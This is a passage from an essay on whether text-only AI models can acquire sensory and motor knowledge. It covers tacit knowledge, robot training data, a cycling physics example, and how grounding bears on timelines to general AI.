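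Together, these arguments suggest that an AI may not need to repeat evolution's work, because text preserves many of the results. A recipe instruction to whisk egg whites until soft peaks form records what cooks learned by eye and hand about when to stop. A model can use that knowledge without having whisked egg whites. But the recipe omits how to move the wrist, because cooks already know or soon find out.

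Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, discusses faces, which people recognise easily but can rarely describe well enough for someone else to recognise them. English speakers also agree less on words for smells than on words for what they see. The Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as sights, so the gap in English comes partly from the language, not only from the sense of smell. A model trained on English would have the same gap. Physical pain is even harder to communicate, though doctors have found that words such as "throbbing" and "burning" give some reliable information about its cause.

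Vision systems learn to recognise faces without descriptions, so a camera can supply what text leaves out about them. In some experiments, a small adapter also let a frozen text-only model answer questions about images. Both findings count against the third premise, since they suggest that details of appearance missing from text can be added later.

Movement is different, because there is no large record of it in any form. Construction Physics explains that each training example for a robot pairs camera images and the robot's current position with its next movement, often given as joint angles. People usually produce these examples by steering a robot through a task. No public collection of them is close in size to the text on the web. This shortage is consistent with the weak action ratings that Xu and colleagues found and with RT-2's lack of new movements.

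Even here, text may be more useful to a machine than to a person. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used cycling as an example of knowledge that people have but cannot state. A rider who leans by an angle θ at speed v keeps from falling by following a curve of roughly

radius = v² / (g · tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 19 metres at 4 metres a second and under 5 metres at half that speed. Nobody learns to cycle from this formula, because nobody can calculate fast enough while wobbling. A computer can, so written physics that is useless to a human learner could help to control a machine.

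A text-trained system can also write programs that train other systems. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the scoring rules for training simulated robots, and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. GPT-4 is not a text-only model, and spinning a pen is easier in simulation than with a real hand. The experiment shows that practice at moving can come after learning language, but not that text can replace that practice, because the hand still needed a great deal of it.

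### Meaning, competence and how soon

Whether a text-only model's words have meaning does not affect when general AI could arrive. In the Chinese Room thought experiment, the man's answers are assumed to be correct. Harnad also separates what a system can do from whether it feels like anything to understand, and says it is unclear why passing even T3 would take more than the ability to do things. A system that designed a working drug would have the same effect on the world whether or not "molecule" meant anything to it. If a lack of grounding makes the system design bad drugs, that is a failure of competence, which researchers can measure.

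Trott gives a reason to doubt that senses are strictly necessary for work that consists of reading and writing. Any test for a text-only model has to describe the problem and accept an answer in words. If that is possible, a system trained on words could in principle learn to solve the problem, though perhaps not the way people do. The same reasoning applies to jobs done through text. Training may still fail to find the solution, or may need far more data than a learner with eyes would, so sensory grounding could affect when AI can do these jobs even where it isn't essential.

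LeCun expects slow progress. He said at Brown University that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. That estimate depends on all three premises holding for competence. The evidence from text-trained models weakens the second premise for colours, places and the properties of objects, and the third for sight. Both remain plausible for skilled movement.

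How much movement matters depends on what counts as general AI. If general AI has to cook, nurse and repair pipes, its arrival could depend on how quickly developers can collect robot data or make simulations realistic enough to replace that data. If it only has to do the work that people do at a computer, lacking animal-like skill would delay it only where that work relies on knowledge that neither text nor images supply. Some computer work is robotics research, so a system that was good at it could also speed up the development of machines that move well.
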